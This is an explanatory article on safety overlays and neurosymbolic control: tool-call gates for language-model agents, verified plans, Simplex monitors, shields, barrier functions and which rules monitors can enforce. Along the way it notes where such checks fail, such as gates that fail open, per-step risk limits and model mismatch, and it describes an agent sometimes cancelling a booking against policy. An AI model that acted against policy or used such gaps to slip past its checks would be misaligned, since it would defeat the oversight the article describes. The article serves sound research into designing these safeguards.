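# Combining rules with probabilistic AI models: safety overlays and integrated reasoning

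## What is the difference between a rule layer and integrated reasoning?

Many AI systems combine a learned model, usually a neural network, with explicit rules. The model handles inputs that are too varied to describe fully in advance, such as camera images or customers' messages. The rules are conditions that people have written down and that a computer can check exactly. There are two basic ways to combine them. A rule layer, or safety overlay, is a deterministic check outside the model that allows, blocks or replaces the model's proposed output. In an integrated system, the rules are part of the computation that produces the decision. The wider field is called neurosymbolic AI, where "symbolic" is the older term for AI that works with explicit facts and logic.

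The learned part is a probabilistic model, which outputs probabilities or samples drawn from them. An image classifier might give 0.93 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "cyclist". A learned controller turns sensor readings into a steering or throttle command, often by sampling from a distribution over commands. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), draws one, and repeats. When it works as an agent, it writes tool calls the same way. These are structured requests, such as "cancel reservation RES123", that other software carries out. Two runs on the same request can produce different calls. A deterministic rule, by contrast, always returns the same answer for the same inputs. It consists of predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as "this flight has departed", joined by "and", "or" and "not".

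Researchers have argued for combining neural networks with rules since at least the 1990s. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999) argued in *Hybrid Neural Systems* that neural networks can do things that are difficult or intractable for a rule-based system, but a network on its own needs a human or a set of rules to interpret it. More recent arguments are about assurance. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) call formal requirements "notoriously difficult to check" in deep networks, because the available proofs often rely on simplified assumptions or very heavy computation. A deterministic solver, by contrast, returns only answers that satisfy every constraint, but it cannot accept a photograph or a paragraph of English as input, as Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on constraint solving.

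### One cancellation, built two ways

Take an airline agent that a customer asks to cancel a booking. The case comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent, with a written policy in its prompt and tools for reading and changing a booking database. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot cancel and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Written as a rule:

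may cancel = not flown AND (booking age ≤ 24 h OR airline cancelled OR business OR (insured AND reason covered))

A formal statement of this sort is a specification. Most of its predicates correspond to entries in the database, but the agent must decide from the customer's message whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. This step from raw input to a true or false predicate is called grounding. The agent's policy document includes a warning that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules, so a forbidden cancellation call still goes through.

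Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy reservation made 26 hours ago because their plans have changed. Nobody has flown yet, the flight is going ahead, and there is no insurance. The model should refuse. With the policy in its prompt, it may well do so, but on another run it may cancel. If it cancels, the tool reports success and nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, deal with this by adding gates, rule layers that check an agent's tool call before it runs. Each gate is a function:

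g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate reads the database but doesn't write to it or call a model. When the model emits the cancellation call, the gate looks up the booking time, fare, insurance and flown segments, finds that no condition for cancelling holds, and rejects the call before it reaches the tool. The model receives a message giving the reason instead of the tool's result, and it can then apologise, propose something else or try again. A system's fallback is what it does after a block. Here the fallback is only a message, while in a vehicle it might be braking. Installing such a gate takes little code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), it meant overriding the one method that every tool call in the benchmark already passes through.

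*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies the rules earlier, before the agent calls any tool. A language model first writes a plan in a small formal language. The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose edges are tool calls, and a condition called a guard decides which edge the agent may take. One example plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and then cancels if the figure is 24 or less and declines otherwise. An automated program verifier, Dafny, checks every path through the plan against the specification. In the paper's simplified version of the policy, every cancellation must follow a check, on the same reservation, that no flight has been flown. The example plan lacks this check, so Dafny rejects it, and the model uses the diagnostic to repair the plan before execution starts. For the customer with the 26-hour-old booking,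 the look-up makes the guard on the cancelling branch false, so the agent sees a plan in which only the refusal remains.

### Taking the rules away

Rules form a separate layer if removing them, with the model, conversation and request unchanged, would leave the model's proposals the same. If the proposals would change, the rules are part of integrated reasoning. Because the model samples, "the same" means that each proposal keeps the same probability. The gate is a rule layer because, without it, the model would write the forbidden cancellation exactly as often, and only the consequences would differ. The planner is part of an integrated system because, without Dafny's checks, the plan that skips the flown-status check would go forward to execution, which changes the proposal itself.

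The rules removed in this test include any that developers used during training. Removing those means imagining the model trained without them, because deleting the rule file afterwards would change nothing. Policy text in the prompt does not count, because although it influences the probabilities, it is just another input to the model and nothing evaluates it exactly. The test applies to one proposal at a time, because after a gate blocks a call, the model reads the reason and its next proposal depends on it. The gate therefore influences the next call, but it had no part in computing the one it blocked.

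Some systems are hard to classify as either a rule layer or integrated reasoning. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a model's tool calls against rules. With open-weight models, Agent-C can inspect a call while the model is still writing it, back up when the call would break a rule, and steer the model toward different tokens, which is clearly integrated reasoning. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so with closed models Agent-C checks whole calls, discards any that break a rule, and has the model try again. This looks like a rule layer with automatic retries, but it can produce the same result as building the rules into the model's output probabilities. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes call y, and p(C) the total probability of all compliant calls.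 Redrawing without feedback until a call complies yields each compliant call with probability p(y)/p(C), the same as removing the forbidden calls from the model's output distribution and rescaling the rest. Agent-C's actual probabilities will differ because it also gives the model feedback. The method looks like a rule layer if one considers each draw separately and like integration if one considers the whole loop, and probably neither description is more correct.

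### Where rules can enter

Rules can enter a system at four points. The first is training, where developers can turn a requirement into a penalty. They relax the logic into a smooth function, for instance with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that the ordinary training procedure can reduce violations. An airline model trained this way should cancel flown bookings less often, but it could still cancel one. The second point is the output layer, where rules can give zero probability to any output that breaks a constraint. For example, Chiatti and colleagues cite methods that force a language model's text to fit a grammar. The third is inference or planning, where rules can shape a search. In AlphaGo, the rules of Go determine which moves the program may consider, while a network estimates which are promising. Dafny's part in the cancellation plan also belongs here. The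 fourth point is after the system has made a proposal, which is where gates operate. Rules that enter at this last point form a rule layer, and rules that enter at any earlier point make the system integrated.

Real systems often combine several of these approaches. He et al. verify the plan beforehand, then use a monitor to check each tool call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the list of calls already made and tests whether any rule would be broken. They check again because the verifier may run out of attempts before proving everything, and because the agent carrying out the plan is itself a language model that can depart from it. Their promise of conformance, meaning that runs break no rule of the specification, therefore depends on the monitor, which is an ordinary rule layer. The verified plan helps the system look ahead and continue after a call is blocked. When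 a hybrid system reports a perfect safety record, the record may be due to a simple rule layer rather than the more sophisticated components.

Older classifications divide the field by other criteria, and *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (Schmid, 2026) compares several. In 1994 Medsker distinguished loosely coupled, tightly coupled and fully integrated hybrids; a gate would fall near the loose end of that scale. Kautz proposed six types in a 2020 lecture, and much of his notation shows how the neural and symbolic parts are nested. Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) explains that in the type "Symbolic[Neuro]" a symbolic system uses a network as a subroutine, as in AlphaGo, while in "Neuro | Symbolic" a network converts something like pixels into symbols for a reasoning system to manipulate. Kong and colleagues, who use Sudoku as their test case, classify systems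 by what certifies the output, whereas the removal test is based on what produced it. They divide systems into purely neural, architecturally constrained and symbolically integrated, but these names can mislead. "Symbolically integrated" covers any system that verifies or solves with explicit symbols when it runs, so it includes an outside checker that passes the model's answer or substitutes another, which is a rule layer by the removal test. A network whose developers used rules only as a training penalty would meet their definition of "purely neural", even though the rules helped to compute its decisions.

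### Safety, liveness and guarantees

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two types of properties one must prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For the airline, "the agent never cancels a partly flown reservation" is a safety property and "every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this distinction, treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences.

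- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some finite beginning of σ such that no continuation of that beginning lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P.

A safety property is violated at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and it is always still possible for that to happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

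The definitions settle cases that intuition may misjudge. "Check the flown status before cancelling" is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand that the agent act, because a cancellation with no earlier check is an identifiable breach. An agent that refuses every request therefore obeys this rule. "Answer every customer within ten minutes" is also a safety property, but without the deadline it would be a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the same definitions and describes a safety property as one that a finite stretch of a run can definitively refute. This matters for rule layers because they can only check a finite stretch, though establishing exactly what they can enforce requires further analysis.

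A per-decision guarantee is a stronger safety claim than a measured rate. The guarantee holds for every output, given stated assumptions, while the rate describes many outputs together. Kong and colleagues call the distance between them the "Aggregate-Instance Gap". Knowing that a model is right 99.9% of the time does not show whether a particular answer is wrong. Even a record with no violations is only a rate. A system with a true violation rate of about 1.5% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of breaking no rule in 200 independent trials.

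A gate can support the stronger claim that it will block a known forbidden action every time the action comes up. This holds only if the gate's code matches the policy, the database is accurate, and every write passes through the gate. The gate also has to work, and Reddy and colleagues built theirs to fail open, so the original call goes ahead if a gate crashes. They did this to avoid false blocks, which are refusals of permissible actions. That is a defensible choice for an airline, but it means a crash can let a forbidden action through. He and colleagues protect a different assumption, that tools behave as formally described. Their system aborts the run if a tool's result contradicts its description, because a proof about that tool can then no longer be trusted.

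A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and if it contains a mistake, it makes the same mistake every time. When Reddy and colleagues audited their four gates one by one, a deterministic gate on cancellations had a precision of 100% over 161 rejections, while another deterministic gate had a precision of 5%.

Not every second check on the model's output is a rule layer. A popular alternative is to have another language model judge whether the action complies. *PolicyGuard* (2026) does this for the same airline policy, using a verifier model that works from the raw policy text. Such a judge is easy to set up and can handle rules that are hard to formalise, but Reddy and colleagues call it "another stochastic model call", and it makes errors at some rate, as any model does. Lowering the sampling temperature does not solve this. Reddy and colleagues set it to zero for both the simulated customer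 and their agent, the small and now dated gpt-4o-mini. Before they added any gates, 29.6% of single attempts succeeded, but only 8% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would lack a written condition that someone could read and correct.

Developers still use language models as judges because some rules are hard to write as predicates. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent, and 16 of them can be reduced to deterministic checks on tool calls, replies and the database. During training, the checks for the other four relied partly on a language model's judgement. These four include whether the customer explicitly confirmed the action and whether the agent disclosed internal pricing.

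## How does a rule layer keep a learned controller within limits?

A rule layer for a car or an aircraft cannot simply block a command, as a gate can block a cancellation and leave the booking unchanged, because the vehicle keeps moving and its brakes or control surfaces need some command at every moment. The layer must also predict the effects of commands early enough to intervene, which requires a model of how the system responds to them. Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance or safety filtering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a long tutorial on it.

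### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and travels at speed v, both whole numbers. At each step the controller either accelerates, which adds 1 to the speed, or brakes, which subtracts 1 unless the car is already stopped. The car then moves forward by its new speed and crashes if d falls to 0 or less.

At d = 3, v = 3 the car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid it. Braking brings it to d = 1, v = 2, and braking again brings it to d = 0. From d = 4, v = 3 it can stop: braking takes it to d = 2, v = 2, then d = 1, v = 1, and then a standstill at d = 1. A car that brakes at every step from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, so it can avoid the wall exactly when d > v(v − 1)/2.

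| Speed | Distance covered while braking | Smallest distance from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set contains the states from which a given controller can keep the system within the limits forever. The car at d = 3, v = 3 is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

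A rule that checks only the next state can permit a command that makes a crash unavoidable. At d = 6, v = 2, accelerating leads to d = 3, v = 3. The check permits this because the car has not crashed, but from that state no command can prevent a crash. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) criticise older enforcement methods for the same flaw, since those methods change a system's behaviour only when the record of events is about to break the specification.

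### Simplex: handing over to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture deals with the problem by keeping a second controller ready. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the system, and nobody has to prove anything about it. The fallback controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states. A monitor decides at each step which of them is in control:

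1. It reads the current state and the advanced controller's proposed command.
2. It uses a model of the system to predict the state that the command would produce.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that predicted state, the proposed command goes through.
4. Otherwise the fallback's command goes through instead.

The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in the safe set, and every command that the monitor accepts keeps it there. Whenever the monitor rejects a command, the system uses a fallback command that also keeps it in the set. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds for any network, even one that outputs arbitrary commands.

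With a fallback that always brakes, the monitor rejects acceleration at d = 6, v = 2, and the car moves to d = 5, v = 1. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the car still looks safe, because after one step of acceleration, braking would be too late.

The monitor can test whether a state is in the safe set in two ways. It can check the state against a set that engineers worked out in advance, as with the formula v(v − 1)/2 for the car, or it can simulate the fallback from the predicted state to see whether it reaches somewhere known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues say that computing the set in advance can become intractable for complex systems. Simulation is generally easier, but its forecasts become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

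The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its only fallback is to roll the aircraft to wings level and then pull up at 5g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the same argument applies to a learned controller.

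Verifying the fallback can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it by checking plans as the system runs. At every step, an unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's choice and should end in a permanently safe state, such as a standstill. A checker simulates the sequence. If it passes, it becomes the stored backup plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the old plan, which has already passed. For example, at d = 6, v = 2 the car might hold the stored plan "brake, brake". If the planner proposes "accelerate, brake, brake, brake", the car would hit the wall, so the checker rejects the proposal and the car brakes.

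This is provably safe whatever either controller does, provided that the first stored plan is safe and the checker is correct. A checker that rejected every new plan would also meet that guarantee, so the paper proves a second theorem, that the advanced controller's command goes through at every step if the controllers and the checker are all good enough. In the paper's simulation, 15 F-16s under neural-network control crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. In a demonstration without the checks, two aircraft flown by the networks collided.

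### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested Simplex with neural controllers on two physical machines. They ran the network and the safety code on the same chip but isolated them with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate parts. A fault or cyber-attack on the network's side could then affect the motors only through the safety code.

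The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. A network with 769 parameters balanced the pole, and the fallback was a conventional linear controller. The monitor computed the index xᵀPx, where x lists the angles and angular velocities of the arm and pole, and P is a matrix chosen so that the fallback can restore balance from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid alternation. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond, while the full loop through the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. After a strong push, the network was driving the pole toward a fall when the monitor switched to the fallback, which restored balance.

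This implementation left out step 2 of the procedure above. It checked the current state instead of the predicted one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pole beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires the prediction. They omitted it because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that the problem never occurred. The evidence for the pendulum's safety is therefore experimental, and this implementation lacks the full architecture's guarantee for each decision.

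The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner to define three zones around the rover. The outer two capped its speed at 1.5 and 1 metres per second, and the innermost triggered a stop that a human had to clear. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, the rover weaved more and triggered the speed limits several times, but it reached the end without colliding or needing a safety stop. The paper reports individual runs rather than a failure rate over many trials, so the results show that the mechanism can work but give little indication of how often it would fail.

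### Shield synthesis: computing which actions are safe

A Simplex monitor checks whether one particular fallback can keep the system safe from a given state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute whether there is any course of action that would keep it safe. Their method was designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Its inputs are a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic, and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states.

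An algorithm combines the two into a game. On each turn the environment does anything that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The algorithm finds the states from which the system can always win:

1. Begin with W, the set of all states that do not break the specification.
2. Delete any state in which some move by the environment leaves the system with no action that leads back into W.
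3. Repeat until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In the states that remain, permit exactly the actions that lead to a state in W.

In symbols, each pass computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every observation l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ}

where g is a state of the game, l is the environment's move, a is the system's action and δ gives the next state.

For the car, W starts as the set of all states with d ≥ 1. The first pass deletes d = 1, v = 2, because the car hits the wall even if it brakes. The second pass deletes d = 3, v = 3, because braking leads to the state just deleted and accelerating causes a crash. The state d = 4, v = 3 stays in W through every pass. At d = 6, v = 2, the shield allows braking but blocks acceleration, which leads to a deleted state.

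The environment in the car example never has a choice, but it does in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' own examples. A 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The algorithm derived this limit, which nobody had specified, from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

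The researchers also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next.

A shield can apply the result before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the post-posed shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield works with a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield, whereas a preemptive shield requires an agent that can accept a list. By the removal test, only the post-posed shield is strictly a rule layer, because the preemptive shield's list affects what the agent proposes. Both shields use the same set W and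 the same safety proof.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in four settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls, staying on bombs for too long or colliding with a moving opponent. The shields for these two worlds took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

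The fourth setting was the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the shield required a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers when it had oxygen to spare. The agent broke neither rule, and the score did not change. The agent received only screen images, but the shield read oxygen and depth directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test a rule layer that must get its facts from a camera.

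### Training with a shield and deploying without one

A shield that operates during training prevents accidents while the agent explores, but may also keep it from learning what to avoid. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues studied this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a two-player version of the game Snake in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first and loses if it runs into the other. At each crossing, the shield calculated the probability of a collision within a limited number of steps and blocked corridors that were too risky.

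With a simple learning agent and a 15-step horizon, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded agent won 54. The shield was active in training and in these test games, so this comparison doesn't show which use of the shield mattered. A later experiment separated the two uses, with a deep-learning agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Some of the shields also penalised the agent for every blocked action, to teach it which actions were dangerous. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that blocked moves with more than a 1% risk.

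| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

The agents that trained under a shield performed much worse once it was removed. Penalties for blocked actions helped, but only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a collision is a clearer training signal than a penalty for a move that might cause one several steps later. With a shield in the test games, all four agents performed about equally well, and the difference between 913 and 925 wins is small enough to be chance.

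The choice of training method therefore made little difference to these final results for systems that kept their shield. It does affect safety during training. An agent can crash thousands of times in a simulator without doing harm, but a physical robot needs protection from its first attempt. The results give clear reason to avoid only one combination, which is training with a shield and then removing it.

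### Barrier functions: finding the nearest safe command

Steering angles and throttle settings vary continuously, so a rule layer can adjust an unsafe command slightly where a Simplex monitor would replace it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that do this by solving a small optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U, subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0

Here x is the current state, u_des is the learned controller's command, and U is the set of commands the hardware can carry out. The expression ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared distance between a candidate command u and u_des, so the solution is the permitted command closest to u_des. If u_des satisfies the constraint, it goes through unchanged.

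The constraint usually comes from a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. This allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system cannot cross the boundary. For a system that obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes its motion without any command and g the effect of the command, the requirement becomes a linear constraint with a = ∇h·g and b = ∇h·f + αh. The symbol ∇h is the gradient, which gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state.

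In continuous time the car's distance falls at rate v, and the command u is its acceleration, between −1 and 1. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so a suitable barrier function is h = 2d − v². Its rate of change is −2v − 2vu, and for a car that is moving forward the constraint works out as u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1. With α = 1, a speed of 2 and a learned controller that always wants full acceleration, the filter gives these commands:

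| Distance | h | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 (full acceleration) |
| 4 | 4 | 0 (constant speed) |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 (half braking) |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

A Simplex monitor with a braking fallback would switch the car directly from full acceleration to full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. The filter is smoother, but it guarantees safety only if the constraint has a solution everywhere in the safe set. The car's constraint always does, because full braking satisfies it whenever h is at least zero. For more complicated systems, finding an h whose constraint always has a solution there is often the hard part. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a method restricted to affine (straight-line) barrier functions, which are easy to compute but overly conservative.

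The two models of the car give different results for d = 4, v = 3. In the step-by-step model, the car slows down before it moves, so it can stop in time. In continuous time, it needs a distance of 4.5 and will crash. Each calculation is correct for its own model, but only one can be correct for a given real car.

### The environment model

All three mechanisms depend on a model of this kind, and their guarantees do not extend beyond it. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their game, which counts as won if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. The shield guarantees nothing after that point. They argue that some model is unavoidable because whether an action is safe depends on the situation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that several well-known methods treat the safety-relevant part of the environment as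 fully known. The rover's zones were not derived from equations, but they still contained an implicit model. Nesti and colleagues set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, and a more slippery floor would need different limits.

Building the model is also a practical obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer (2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*) say that shielding is rarely used in reinforcement learning research, even though its theory is well developed. They blame the lack of convenient tools and the skill needed to write a formal model that leaves out irrelevant detail without losing the guarantee. Their software library provides tools, but users still have to write the model themselves, except in a set of practice environments.

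Shields are also harder to compute for large environments. A shield computed in advance must cover every reachable state. In a game comparable to Snake, computing one that looked ten steps ahead took about six hours. Könighofer and colleagues' Snake shield considered only the situations that could arise next, and could look 17 steps ahead in under a second. Its computation time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the method sets no upper limit on that time, so it suits agents that can wait. Another approach is to divide the safety requirements into parts. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, report that this kept agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

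Even an accurate model is harder to use when outcomes are random. Suppose the car's brakes fail on one step in ten, leaving the speed unchanged. A car that starts from rest at d = 6 reaches d = 5 at speed 1, and it will crash only if the brakes then fail five times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A classical shield forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable, so it would never let the car move.

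Probabilistic shields therefore use a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most δ, or the least risky action if none qualifies. With δ = 5%, the car may set off. At d = 7, v = 2 it may not accelerate, because that leads to d = 4, v = 3. The brakes must then work three times in a row, so the risk is 1 − 0.9³, about 27%.

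Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes a separate 5% risk twenty times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of failing, even though the shield approved every step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual threshold shields guarantee no overall level of safety, and proves that no shield can fix this without blocking some safe agents. For example, suppose a coin toss sends an agent left or right, each side offers one harmless action and one that always causes a crash, and the specification allows a crash probability of 50%. An agent that would take the crashing action on only one side meets the specification, but an agent that would take it on both sides always crashes. When the agent is on the left, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the right. The shield must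 therefore either allow the crashing action on both sides, which is unsafe, or forbid it on at least one, which blocks an agent that meets the specification. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that guarantee an overall level of safety by taking the agent's history into account, though permissive ones can require large sets of recorded histories.

### The cost of intervening too often

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. An unnecessary intervention takes the controls away from a fighter pilot who is flying low on purpose. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

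A 1995 study investigated how late the system could act by having pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

The experiments involved similar compromises. In training with a more cautious Snake agent, the shield with a 1% risk limit did slightly worse than one with a 50% limit, because it kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk and let the opponent eat its own apples first. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have repeatedly stopped the rover unnecessarily. Even a shield proven to interfere as little as possible can block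 too much, because the proof is relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction allows for water flowing in faster than the pipe can deliver it, the shield will keep the valve closed at levels where opening it is safe.

How much interference is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift, whose doors cause a short delay if they reopen unnecessarily but can injure a person they fail to detect.

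## Which kinds of rule can a layer enforce from outside?

Gates, Simplex monitors and shields all act on a single run of a system while it is in progress. Computer security researchers call such a mechanism a monitor, and since about 2000 they have worked out which rules one can enforce. To enforce a rule, a monitor must be sound, meaning that every run it lets through obeys the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves alone any run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing almost any prohibition.

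### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe a system's steps and halt the system if the next step would break the policy. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In the argument, p(σ) means that run σ is acceptable, τσ is the run τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

1. The monitor observes one run, so the policy must be a verdict on each run separately. A system satisfies it exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
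2. The monitor has no information about future steps, and the system might stop at any moment. If a finite beginning τ would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor must prevent it, even if the next step would have put things right. So if p(τ) is false, p(τσ) must be false for every σ.
3. The monitor can reject a run only at some particular step. So if p(σ) is false, p(σ[..i]) must already be false for some finite i.

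Steps 2 and 3 together imply that every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

Under the rule "after writing a file, the agent must read it back", a monitor has to allow or forbid each write the agent proposes. If it allows the write, the run may end before the agent reads the file back, which breaks the rule. If it forbids the write, it also stops agents that would have read the file back. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

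Safety properties are comparatively easy to enforce. Schneider uses an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", to forbid sending messages after reading a file. The second state has no transition for sending. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so a developer can write one small monitor per rule.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. Given correct values for its predicates, a deterministic gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which beginnings of a run are still acceptable. The only exception is a policy that no run satisfies. Allowing the gate to substitute a different call doesn't expand the set of policies it can enforce.

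### Monitors that can hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more if it can delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can keep an action in a buffer, report to the program that it succeeded, and carry it out only when the whole sequence is known to be permitted. Suppose that every batch of database changes must end with an audit entry:

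| Agent's call | Actions held back | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Change A | Change A | None |
| Change B | Change A, change B | None |
| Audit entry | None | Change A, change B, audit entry |

If the agent stops after change B, the database contains no unaudited change. If it finishes, change A, change B and the audit entry take effect later but in the same order. This rule is not a safety property, because the sequence "change A, change B" violates it and adding an audit entry corrects the violation.

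Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce any rule that is a renewal property, provided that a program can check finite runs against the rule and that doing nothing complies with it. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid, so during a valid infinite run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release everything it holds. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

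A monitor that holds back actions until every open ticket is closed cannot enforce the rule "every support ticket is eventually closed". A busy help desk may always open a new ticket before it closes the previous one. Every ticket is eventually closed, but at least one is open at every moment, so the monitor could never release the later actions.

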